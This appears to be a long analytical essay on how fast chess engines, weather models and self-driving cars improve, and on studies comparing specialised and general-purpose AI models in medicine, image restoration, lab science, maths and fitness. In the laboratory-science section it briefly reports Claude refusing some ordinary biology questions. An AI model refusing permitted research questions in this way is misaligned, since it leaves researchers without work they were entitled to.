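Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, brought neural networks to chess engines on ordinary computers. Its network, NNUE, is small, and after each move the engine recalculates only the part that depends on the pieces that moved. This let Stockfish judge positions better while keeping its fast search. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the gain at roughly 130 rating points, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) at around 80.

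The switch added 130 points, equal to about two or three years of ordinary progress at 47 points a year. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) treats a gain of E points as equivalent to speeding up the computer by a factor of e^(E/143). By that rule, a 130-point gain is equivalent to using a computer two and a half times as fast. The jump is real but small compared with AlphaFold2's effect on protein prediction.

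Gains from new network designs have continued. Leela Chess Zero, an open engine modelled on AlphaZero, gained over 100 points when its developers replaced a convolutional network with a transformer of about the same size. *Chessformer* reports this result from 2,000 games at each of three speeds of play. Engines with the new network also beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. Stockfish's developers benefit too, because they train their own network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. A breakthrough in one engine therefore soon helps its rivals, much as AlphaFold2 helped other protein research groups.

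### How draws compress the scale

The Elo system counts a draw as half a win, so frequent draws limit how far apart two ratings can be. If two engines draw 90% of their games and the better one wins the rest, it scores 55%, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 35 points. If they drew half their games and the better one still won the rest, the gap would be 191 points. With 98% draws, the gap could not exceed 7 points.

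Draws become more common as both sides make fewer mistakes. They also became more common among human professionals after Stockfish 12 appeared. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* suggests this happened because players could now trust an engine's recommended moves when preparing. The pandemic interrupted play at the same time, so the cause is harder to establish.

Stockfish's developers count game pairs as well as points to get more information from each test. In a pair, the two engines play the same opening twice and swap colours, so neither benefits from getting the better side.

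| Version | Gain over the previous version (Elo) | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

Progress per version looks steady in Elo points but seems to slow sharply in game pairs won. Both can be true if fewer pairs were tied in the later tests, and the number of ties depends partly on the openings and the time allowed. Progress looks fast when measured by speed. Stockfish 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. The two came out about three years apart, so efficiency doubled roughly every 15 months.

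Over longer periods, the gains are obvious on any scale. *PAWN* (2026) gives the first Stockfish, from 2008, an estimated rating of 2747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692. At that gap, the old version would probably win fewer than one game in a hundred.

### How forecasters measure skill

Weather forecasters often measure progress in lead time, which is how many days ahead they can forecast before accuracy falls below a fixed level. To calculate the anomaly correlation, a common measure of accuracy, they subtract the normal weather for the place and season from both the forecast and the actual weather, then measure how well the remaining differences match. Without the subtraction, a forecast would score highly just for predicting that July will be warmer than January.

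Centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. They score these with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = average distance between forecasts and outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts

Lower scores are better. If an ensemble forecasts 10 and 14 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 12, the first term is 2. The average distance between pairs is also 2 (counting each forecast's zero distance from itself), and half of that is subtracted, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A single forecast of 10 degrees would score 2. The second term lowers the score when an ensemble shows real uncertainty, while the first raises it when the forecasts are spread too widely.

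### A day per decade

Weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of lead time per decade, according to Bauer et al. (2015). A six-day forecast in 2015 was therefore about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth) had earlier reported a similar gain for the northern hemisphere.

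Thompson and colleagues report that the United States weather agency's average error in temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, or by about 1.5% a year. The agency's computing power grew enormously over that period, and each tenfold increase went with a reduction in error of only a third of a degree.

Even this steady record had pauses. The main skill score of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leading global centre, did not rise for more than three years after 2009 (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013, *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*). Yet tests before each upgrade had shown that the forecasting system was improving.

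Weather is harder to predict in some years than in others. To allow for this, ECMWF reruns past forecasts with a version of its system that has not changed since 2007, so any change in that version's scores must come from the weather or the observations. Its scores rose by about 1.5% per decade from 2001, probably because of better observations. Part of the historical gain in weather forecasting therefore probably came from satellites and other instruments rather than from models.

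### What learned weather models added

Traditional weather models solve physical equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move. Learned models such as GraphCast instead train on past weather. Most use ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physical model. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), learned models began to rival or beat physical ones in 2022.

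ECMWF put its learned model, AIFS, into daily use in February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts in July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS's errors are typically 5 to 15% lower than the physical model's for forecasts several days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to between half a day and a full day of extra lead time. A gain of that size would have taken five to ten years at the historical pace. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy the physical model needs to make a forecast.

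The learned model is worse than the physical model in some respects. Although it predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better, it tends to underestimate their strength. It divides the atmosphere into cells about 31 kilometres wide, compared with 9 for the physical model, so it shows less local detail. When ECMWF checked both ensembles against weather stations, the physical one still predicted wind speed near the ground better.

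Physical models also improved during this period. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that an upgrade to the physical model in late 2024 produced the largest gain in forecast skill in over a decade. The learned model is therefore ahead of a physical model that was itself improving unusually fast.

Results have been mixed since that first large improvement. The centre's advisory committee noted in October 2025 that AIFS and several similar models had become slightly less accurate over the previous year. This may be because the weather was less predictable, which could also explain the results after 2009.

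AIFS v2 followed in May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that it gained about three days of lead time in the stratosphere over the first version, and that it predicts wave heights with about 10% less error than the physical model. But in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report slightly worse results on some standard scores, because the new version's forecasts are less blurred. They consider the sharper forecasts more useful despite the lower scores. Image upscalers face the same trade-off between sharpness and scores.

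AIFS also still depends on the physical system. Each AIFS forecast starts from ECMWF's analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines observations with the physical model. When ECMWF changed that model in 2026, errors in the first AIFS version's forecasts of temperatures near the ground grew by up to 20%. Developers had to retrain it on five months of data from the new system. Even after retraining, errors in Arctic temperatures rose by up to 30% when Chantry and colleagues checked the forecasts against the new analysis, though the increase was less evident against observations.

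In May 2026 ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and other learned models from outside the centre, which ends a useful side-by-side record.

### Why driving reliability improves slowly

A weather model with a low average error can be useful even if it underestimates a few cyclones, but a car that handles almost every mile well can still be too dangerous to use without a driver. A car that goes from one serious failure per 100 miles to one per 1,000 has become ten times as reliable. Its share of trouble-free miles rises only from 99% to 99.9%, so a test of average skill would show almost no progress.

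In METR's data on Tesla, the time between driver interventions doubled about every 20 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years, and going from one intervention per 1,000 miles to one per million would take more than 16 years. Interventions are only a rough guide to crashes, because a nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, and another driver may fail to take over in time to prevent a crash.

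Reliability can improve slowly even when developers fix faults at a constant rate, because they usually find and fix the common faults first. Suppose a car has 1,000 kinds of fault, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Fixing the ten most common faults removes 39% of failures. Fixing the next ten removes another 9% of the original number, and the ten after that only 5%. Faults need not follow this exact pattern, but any long list of rare problems has a similar effect.

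Developers also need more evidence as failures become rarer. If serious crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs about 3/r miles without a serious crash. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, showing that a car has a lower rate would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need six years. If the company changed the software substantially in that time, the earlier miles would be weaker evidence about the new version.

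Less serious crashes are more common, so companies can measure sooner whether their cars are getting better at avoiding them. But a car that avoids more minor collisions than people do is not necessarily better at avoiding the rare situations that cause deaths.

Chess has neither problem, because engines can play thousands of games a day and a lost game harms nobody. Stockfish's developers test over 10,000 possible improvements a year. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the actual weather every day, although they too have few examples of rare events such as extreme storms.

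### Two earlier comparisons across fields

Grace studied how fast algorithms improve in six areas of computing, only one of which included chess. Gains from better algorithms were usually 50% to 100% as large as those from faster hardware. Progress mostly came in small steps and was fairly smooth over several years.

Individual rates varied widely. SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logic puzzles, improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions. Some programs for planning problems, such as scheduling factory production, roughly doubled in speed each year. Go programs gained about one stone a year, a stone being the unit of handicap given to a weaker player. The largest number that computers had factored into primes grew by about 5.5 digits a year.

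Grace warned that some of these examples had attracted attention because they improved quickly. Selection made a large difference for SAT solvers, where surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress than the competitions did. Even within the competitions, performance improved about twice as fast on hard problems as on easy ones. The study also ended in 2013, just as deep learning began to transform image recognition, and most of its examples involve no machine learning. It supports the view that narrow fields often improve steadily, but it provides little evidence about how often neural networks now cause leaps.

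The AI Impacts figures for crossing the human range, from three years for sorting photographs to about 49 for chess, suggest much larger differences between fields. Much of that difference disappears when counting from the first attempts. AI Impacts counts more than 14 years of earlier attempts at sorting photographs, which brings that total to at least 17 years. Chess programs played at a beginner's level almost from the start, so their total is still about 49. Chess then took at most about three times as long as sorting photographs, rather than 16 times.

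Neither comparison contains a long series of leaps like those in protein prediction. Among the fields in the table below, only learned weather models made a leap equal to many years of ordinary progress. For rain forecasts, that leap was equal to five to ten years.

| Domain | Unit | Period | Rate | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Elo points | 1957 to 2019 | About 38 a year | Steady over decades, with jumps worth a few years' progress |
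| Physical weather models | Days of lead time at equal accuracy | Decades up to 2015 | About one day per decade | Steady, with a pause after 2009 |
| Learned weather models | Error compared with ECMWF's physical model | 2022 to 2025 | From rivalling physical models to 5–15% less error | A leap, then mixed results |
| Self-driving cars (Tesla) | Time between driver interventions | Up to 2025 | About 1.5 times longer each year | Data too rough to tell |

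## Tests of specialised and general-purpose models on the same task

The records for upscalers, protein predictors, chess engines and weather models mostly compare specialised systems with their predecessors. Comparing them with general-purpose models requires giving both the same task. Researchers have done this most often in medicine, and less often in image restoration and laboratory science. Each test measures how far ahead one kind of model was at one date, and some of the results depend heavily on who asked the questions and who graded the answers.

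### Opposite results on doctors' questions

OpenEvidence is an AI service that answers doctors' clinical questions and cites the medical literature. Two studies that appeared in June 2026 compared it with leading general-purpose models, and it did clearly worse than them in one study and clearly better in the other.

Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and his colleagues published the unfavourable study in *Nature Medicine*. They compared OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with the general-purpose models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The systems answered 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam (the MedQA benchmark), 500 items from HealthBench (OpenAI's collection of health conversations) and 100 questions that doctors had put to NYU Langone's own GPT system. Dennstädt gives the scores in *Medicine*,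 an article for the German technology site heise.

| System | Exam questions (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google Search AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

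The exam questions are the weakest evidence. Claude answered only three more of the 500 correctly than OpenEvidence, which could easily be chance. The HealthBench gap is much larger, but a panel of three AI models did the grading. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the journal's peer reviewers warned that general-purpose models had trained on the answers to such public questions, which could bias the results towards those models.

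The hospital's own questions avoid both problems. Three doctors from a group of twelve rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, and two outside experts told Spichak they found this part the most compelling. Google's search summary, which was not designed for doctors, did about as well as the two clinical products, which would be surprising if specialising had a large benefit. However, the doctors found no significant difference in safety, and one of the outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought that overall ratings of this kind favour models that write fluently.

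*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence. The researchers showed 149 doctors pairs of anonymous answers to questions from their own specialty and asked which was better on five criteria. The general-purpose models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the other study also used.

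OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria. On accuracy, its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini lost slightly more often than they won, and GPT-5.5's loss rate was 21 points higher than its win rate. OpenEvidence's largest margin, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources. But the doctors often saw little difference between answers. They rated OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in 38% of direct comparisons, and in the rest they rated the two about equal or preferred Claude.

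### Why the two medical studies disagree

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in the first study and lost to it in the second, so the reversal can't be due to the second study testing weaker general-purpose models. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, but it publishes no version numbers, so outsiders can't check.

Each study took its real questions from a service on one side of the comparison. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other doctors do the same, they send each service the questions it handles best, and each study's real questions favoured the side they came from.

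The two studies' results also differed on HealthBench, which both used, so the origin of the questions can't be the whole explanation. In the first study, OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2 on HealthBench. In the second, doctors who compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions still preferred OpenEvidence on every criterion, although its margin on accuracy fell to 14 points. The main difference was the grading. Feng and colleagues asked specialists which of two answers they would rather have, while HealthBench normally checks an answer against a list of points that doctors wrote in advance, so an answer can score higher by covering more of those points and still be less useful to a specialist.

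Using AI models as graders probably mattered less. When Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs, the models' top choice generally matched the doctors'. The models were much worse at ranking the other systems, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

Length also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. When its answer was shorter, its loss rate on accuracy was 23 percentage points higher than its win rate, but when its answer was longer, it won slightly more often than it lost. Part of its poor result therefore reflects its short answers, which a user can lengthen with one instruction. OpenEvidence won more often than it lost whether its answer was shorter or longer.

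There are also doubts about the independence of both studies. OpenEvidence emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors and paid the roughly 1% who completed it. The researchers, who have no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also rated it the most accurate, though by a smaller margin than account holders did. OpenEvidence accuses Oermann's team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the company had refused the team's request for access to its software for an in-house medical AI. Oermann says the team disclosed its interests as the journal and his institution require.

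The first study is more independent of the companies it tested, while the second has far more graders and matches them to the questions. Together, they suggest that neither kind of system has a large general lead on medical text, because such a lead would be unlikely to reverse with different questions and graders.

### Radiology summaries

Specialised models have a clearer advantage when users want text in a particular style. A radiologist's report on a scan ends with an "impression", a short summary of the findings for the doctor who ordered the scan. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, took 200 reports on cancer patients' CT scans and produced two new impressions for each. One came from a model by the company Rad AI, fine-tuned on two to five years of reports by the four radiologists who wrote the originals. The other came from OpenAI's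 GPT-4.1, which received detailed instructions but no examples.

Ten clinicians compared the impressions without knowing their source. The four original radiologists preferred the specialised model's version more often than GPT-4.1's, by 40 percentage points. Three other radiologists also preferred it more often, by 30 points. Three oncologists, who use such reports to treat patients, had no significant preference.

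The radiologists cared mainly about length. GPT-4.1 wrote 75 words on average, the specialised model 34 and the radiologists 41. On a three-point scale, the original radiologists scored GPT-4.1 at 1.30 for conciseness and the specialised model at 2.84. They rated the two almost identically for correctness (2.87 and 2.88) and found GPT-4.1 slightly more complete. The oncologists found GPT-4.1's longer text slightly clearer. These ratings are good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model the habits of a profession, or of a single department, but they don't show that the specialised model was better at interpreting the scans.

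The study was joint work by Rad AI, which has a commercial interest in the result, and the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. One co-author, Andrew Del Gaizo, is a chief medical information officer at Rad AI, according to TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI*. He says that the general-purpose model stayed wordy even when told to be as concise as possible. But GPT-4.1 was about a year old when the study appeared, and Phadke and colleagues accept that better prompts or some examples might have changed the outcome. There were also few judges, and when the independent radiologists rated the same cases, they agreed on which impression was best hardly more often than they would have by chance.

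### Restoring damaged photographs

Specialised models have their largest measured lead in image restoration, but only in faithfulness to the original. In *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared Nano Banana Pro, Google's general-purpose image generator and editor, with specialised networks on damaged pictures from 40 datasets. They gave Nano Banana Pro short written instructions with the pictures. For upscaling, they compared it with five specialised networks on three sets of images. The table shows PSNR, in decibels, and the naturalness score NIQE, for which lower is better.

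| Images | PSNR, best specialised | PSNR, Nano Banana Pro | NIQE, best specialised | NIQE, Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIV2K | 24.58 | 20.29 | 4.68 | 3.52 |
| RealSR | 26.39 | 23.56 | 5.53 | 4.39 |
| DRealSR | 28.75 | 23.97 | 6.31 | 5.03 |

The gaps of 2.8 to 4.8 dB mean that Nano Banana Pro's squared error was roughly two to three times as large. These scores cannot be compared with the 31 to 34 dB in the NTIRE contest, because the small images here also had blur, noise and compression damage.

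Zuo and colleagues found three kinds of mistake behind the low scores. The model drew leaf veins and stone textures that looked real but differed from the original. It turned blurred writing into sharp but wrong characters, especially in Chinese. It also sometimes added a strip of invented scenery around the edge of the picture. The added strip shifts the rest of the picture, which lowers PSNR sharply even if a viewer would hardly notice. Some of the gap therefore comes from poor alignment rather than poor detail, but the wrong characters would be a serious error wherever someone needs to read them.

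The model did less well on other perceptual measures than on NIQE. Among the six models tested on DIV2K, it came first on NIQE, third on MUSIQ, fifth on CLIP-IQA and last on LPIPS, the only one of these measures that compares the output with the original image. The specialised networks were also not an especially strong comparison. BSRGAN, which had the highest PSNR on all three datasets, dates from 2021.

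Specialised networks lead by much more at removing rain. On photographs of real rain, the best one scored 49.58 dB and Nano Banana Pro scored 32.25 dB, a gap that corresponds to over 50 times the squared error. Two old methods without neural networks also beat Nano Banana Pro on those images. It often removed mist along with the rain, which made the picture clearer but less accurate. The specialised networks had an advantage because their developers had trained them on matching pairs of rainy and clean images from the same datasets.

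Zuo and colleagues tested haze removal on real photographs with no clean version to compare against, so Nano Banana Pro, the general-purpose model, could not score lower for failing to match an original. A specialised network called CORUN still beat it on all three measures on the RTTS set. Nano Banana Pro tended to turn overcast skies bright blue.

The results for Google's newer Nano Banana 2 look better. Sun, Yin and Dong (2026), in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, tested it on old films, surveillance pictures, blurred photographs and other damaged images. They report that its fidelity scores were competitive with those of specialised models, and that viewers consistently preferred its pictures. They also found over-enhanced and inconsistent details that neither the usual quality scores nor the viewers reliably caught, so viewers' preference is poor evidence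 that a restored picture is accurate.

The two studies can't be compared to measure Google's progress, because they used different images and have only one specialised model, DiffBIR, in common. The four specialised models in the later study all use image generators to produce realistic detail, which usually lowers PSNR. In the earlier study, DiffBIR's PSNR on DIV2K was 0.9 dB lower than BSRGAN's. Being competitive on fidelity with the later study's models is therefore easier than matching the best networks trained for PSNR.

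Results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Sun and colleagues tried 12 prompts, and Nano Banana 2's average PSNR ranged from 22.0 to 23.4 dB. Asking it to preserve the original content reduced severe errors, such as inserted objects or badly distorted shapes, from an average of 2 to 0.5 per prompt across 35 images. The prompt with the lowest PSNR had the best scores on all three measures that don't compare the output with the original. A few words can thus make the same model's output more faithful or more attractive, so a test with one simple prompt, like the one by Zuo and colleagues, may understate what the model can do.

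### Interpreting laboratory results

In laboratory science, general-purpose models had a large lead over specialised ones on a test that requires reading images but answering in words or numbers. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, collected 1,116 questions from working researchers in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question presents evidence, such as spectra, microscope images or stained gels, and asks for a conclusion it supports. Experts revised or removed questions that someone could answer from the text alone.

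The 24 general-purpose models answered 37.3% correctly on average, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, reached 54.9%. The best specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, reached 29.0% and outscored several general-purpose models. Web search and a tool for running code raised the highest score only to 56.1%, so missing facts were probably not the main difficulty.

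All four specialised models belong to the Intern-S family, because few science models can read the images, so the test mainly compares one line of models with the rest of the industry. Han and many of the co-authors work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the general-purpose ones, but none of the top three models was Alibaba's. An AI model graded the answers against a fixed option or number, which leaves less room for bias than grading a long medical explanation. Claude's refusals to answer some biology questions counted as errors, which slightly lowered the general-purpose average.

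### Overtaking in mathematics

In competition mathematics, the lead can pass quickly between specialised and general-purpose models. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

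A year later, in 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a general-purpose reasoning model had solved five of the six new problems, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. Specialised provers had improved too. The start-up Harmonic announced that its prover, Aristotle, had also solved five of the six, with computer-checked proofs.

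General-purpose models caught up with the specialised ones within a year but did not pull far ahead. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so the rise from 28 to 35 points doesn't measure the rate of progress. The bigger change was in convenience, since nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language any more. Formal provers still have the advantage that readers don't need to take their proofs on trust or check them by hand.

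### Does the type of output decide the winner?

In these results, general-purpose models tend to do well when the answer is in language, and specialised models when the output is a dense set of measurements. A plausible reason is that a medical answer can be worded in many acceptable ways, so a model that has learned to write sensible text is already close to what the user wants. By contrast, a colour photograph of 2,000 by 1,400 pixels consists of 8.4 million numbers, and an error in any of them lowers the PSNR. Developers train specialised upscalers to reduce that error, whereas a general-purpose image generator learns mainly to produce believable pictures.

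The pattern has exceptions. OpenEvidence beat the general-purpose models in one of the two medical studies, and radiologists preferred a specialised model's summaries, although both tasks involve only text. Chess is another exception. A move takes only a few characters to write, but Stockfish examines millions of positions to choose it, and a language model is unlikely to match that by writing out its reasoning.

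Medical images complicate the pattern further. MedGemma, a family of Google models adapted to medicine, answers in text. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma's developers found it better than much larger general-purpose models on tasks involving medical images. Han and colleagues' laboratory questions also combine images with written answers, but on those, general-purpose models did far better than specialised ones. The difference may come from the training data, though nobody has tested that explanation on these two cases. Hospitals hold huge numbers of similar scans with expert reports, while laboratory evidence comes in many forms, each with relatively few examples.

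How strictly the task defines a good output seems to matter more than whether the output is text. The clearest example is Nano Banana 2, whose pictures viewers can prefer even when the details are wrong, while a fidelity score measures how closely the same pictures match the original. The radiologists wanted one narrow style of writing, and the model that had learned it from their own reports did best. Specialised models should therefore have the largest advantage on tasks where only one output or a narrow range is acceptable, and where developers have many examples of what is acceptable. This version of the pattern explains more of the results, but it came from those same results, so it needs testing on new tasks.

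It is also consistent with general-purpose models winning on strict tasks, such as Olympiad problems and questions about a gel, which have a definite standard of correctness. Those models can do well there because they can reason towards the answer in language, which nobody can do for 8 million pixel values.

### Old opponents and unknown ingredients

Most of these comparisons are between systems that differ in much more than specialisation, including size. The most expensive general-purpose model in the MedGemma study cost 500 times as much to run as the smallest MedGemma. A small specialised model that scores slightly lower than such a model may still be the better choice for a hospital with a limited budget, and its developers may have got more performance out of each unit of computing.

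*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models, apart from the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, did no better than several general-purpose ones. According to the paper, this doesn't show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation, scale of training and overall ability.

A specialised model's published lead can be out of date if the model was tested against older general-purpose models. *GastroGPT*, published in August 2025, describes a specialised model for digestive diseases. Experts gave GastroGPT 8.1 out of 10 on ten simulated cases, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. Google had renamed Bard as Gemini a year and a half before the paper was published, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5. The result may have been accurate when the experts did their ratings, but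 it did not show which model was the best choice for a doctor in 2025.

Such delays usually favour whichever side has the newer model. Medical researchers need months to recruit experts and get through peer review, and developers of general-purpose models release new versions in the meantime. But in image restoration, Zuo and colleagues compared a new Google model with specialised networks from several years earlier. The specialised networks still scored higher on PSNR, which makes their lead more convincing.

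*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that specialised models with only 345 million parameters did substantially better than much larger general-purpose models that received instructions and examples but no further training. The general-purpose models of 2026 beat clinical products in one major study and lost to them in another. Together with BloombergGPT's loss of its lead in finance and the change in mathematics, this suggests that general-purpose models have improved relative to specialised ones on tasks whose output is text. The medical evidence is only suggestive, because the 2023 models were tested on different tasks and the researchers knew how the specialised ones had been trained, whereas OpenEvidence is a commercial product.

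The makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI have not disclosed which models their products run on, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Either product could combine a general-purpose model with instructions and a medical library. If so, Oermann's study may partly have compared new general-purpose models with older or cheaper ones, and the study by Feng and colleagues may have measured what a good library adds to a general-purpose model. Neither result would then be much evidence about the effects of training a model for medicine.

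Dennstädt reports that Oermann's team suspects the general-purpose models lead because they have larger training sets and are developed faster. Faster development bears directly on the rate of improvement. If a clinical product runs on a general-purpose model but adopts each new version six months late, it will trail in most tests while improving at the same rate.

Researchers would learn much more about rates of improvement from repeated tests than from another single comparison. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so researchers could put the same questions to later versions of all four systems. They would still have to pay doctors to compare the new answers with the old ones, and replace any questions that developers had since used for training.

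## Experiments on what specialisation adds

Several research teams have tried to isolate the effect of specialising by holding a model's size, its data or its task fixed. The ideal experiment would take two copies of one model, train one further on material from a single field and the other for the same amount on broad material, and then test both in that field. None of the studies below does exactly this, so each result has other possible explanations.

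### Extra training for the same model

*Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (Zhao, Yang and Jiang, 2026) describes FitOne, a family of language models for fitness coaching built from Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 models in three stages. The researchers first continued pre-training on 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from exercise guidelines, textbooks, research papers and general sources. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions and on questions with worked reasoning that AI models had written from the fitness material. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct multiple-choice answers, advice of the kind experts prefer, and exercise plans in the required format.

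FitOne-8B and Qwen3-8B have the same design and 8 billion parameters each, so size can't explain a difference between them. On questions from the CSCS exam for strength and conditioning coaches, FitOne-8B scored 78.51 and Qwen3-8B scored 69.64. FitOne-8B also did better on the ACSM-EP exam for exercise physiologists. Zhao and colleagues also tested versions with some of the stages missing.

| Stages added to Qwen3-8B | CSCS | ACSM-EP | General tests |
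|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.64 | 51.59 | 67.90 |
| Continued pre-training | 72.15 | 53.82 | 66.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.80 | 52.91 | 69.45 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 75.33 | 54.10 | 69.80 |
| All three (FitOne-8B) | 78.51 | 56.79 | 70.83 |

The first stage gives the clearest evidence that the fitness material itself helped. It raised both exam scores by more than 2 points while the general score fell, and leaving it out of the full programme lowered each exam score by about 3 points. The rest of the gain is harder to interpret because the later stages also improved the general score. Part of their benefit probably came from practice at reasoning, which would have helped in any field. Zhao and colleagues would have had to give Qwen3-8B a matching amount of extra general training to separate the effect of this practice from that of specialisation.

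The training also included exam-style questions, and Zhao and colleagues don't describe checking whether any came from the exams. As a partial control, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on individual exam topics. On exercise technique, this raised its score from 64.1 to 72.1, but FitOne-8B scored 79.7 without such tuning. Practice at one kind of question is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

An older and stricter study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), found much less benefit in medicine. It compared ten medical language models with the general-purpose models they were adapted from. Because a prompt that suits one model can handicap another, Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model separately, trying up to 110 combinations of format and examples. They counted a win only when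 the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

On questions about patients' notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and lost in 56.7%. On exam-style questions about medical knowledge, they won 12.4% and lost 38.2%. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test's own training questions. The medical models then led by an average of 1.6 points on medical knowledge, but had no consistent lead on patients' notes.

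Some of the losses had little to do with medicine. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to reply with one of the permitted answer letters, the medical models' loss rate on knowledge questions without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. The extra training had apparently made some models worse at replying in the required form. An improvement in that same skill may explain the two biggest successes, Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel, which won at least three quarters of their comparisons on patients' notes without examples. Their base model had not been trained to follow instructions, and their developers had added conversations to the medical data.

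The two studies differ in what the extra training could add. Most of the medical models were trained on published research articles, which may already have been in the base models' training data. FitOne's developers combined textbooks with a long programme of reasoning practice. Jeong and colleagues searched for each model's best prompt separately and tested whether gains were statistically significant. FitOne's developers don't report doing either, and both omissions can exaggerate a gain. But FitOne outscored its base model on both exams at all five sizes that Zhao and colleagues tried, so the specialised training probably helped, though the exact gain is uncertain.

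### The same data in a larger model

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, compares a trillion-parameter science model with Biology-Instruction, a model that specialises in DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Both trained on the same underlying biological data, but Intern-S1-Pro also handles mathematics, code and ordinary images. It is therefore the broader model here, although in their test on laboratory evidence, Han and colleagues counted the Intern-S family as specialised.

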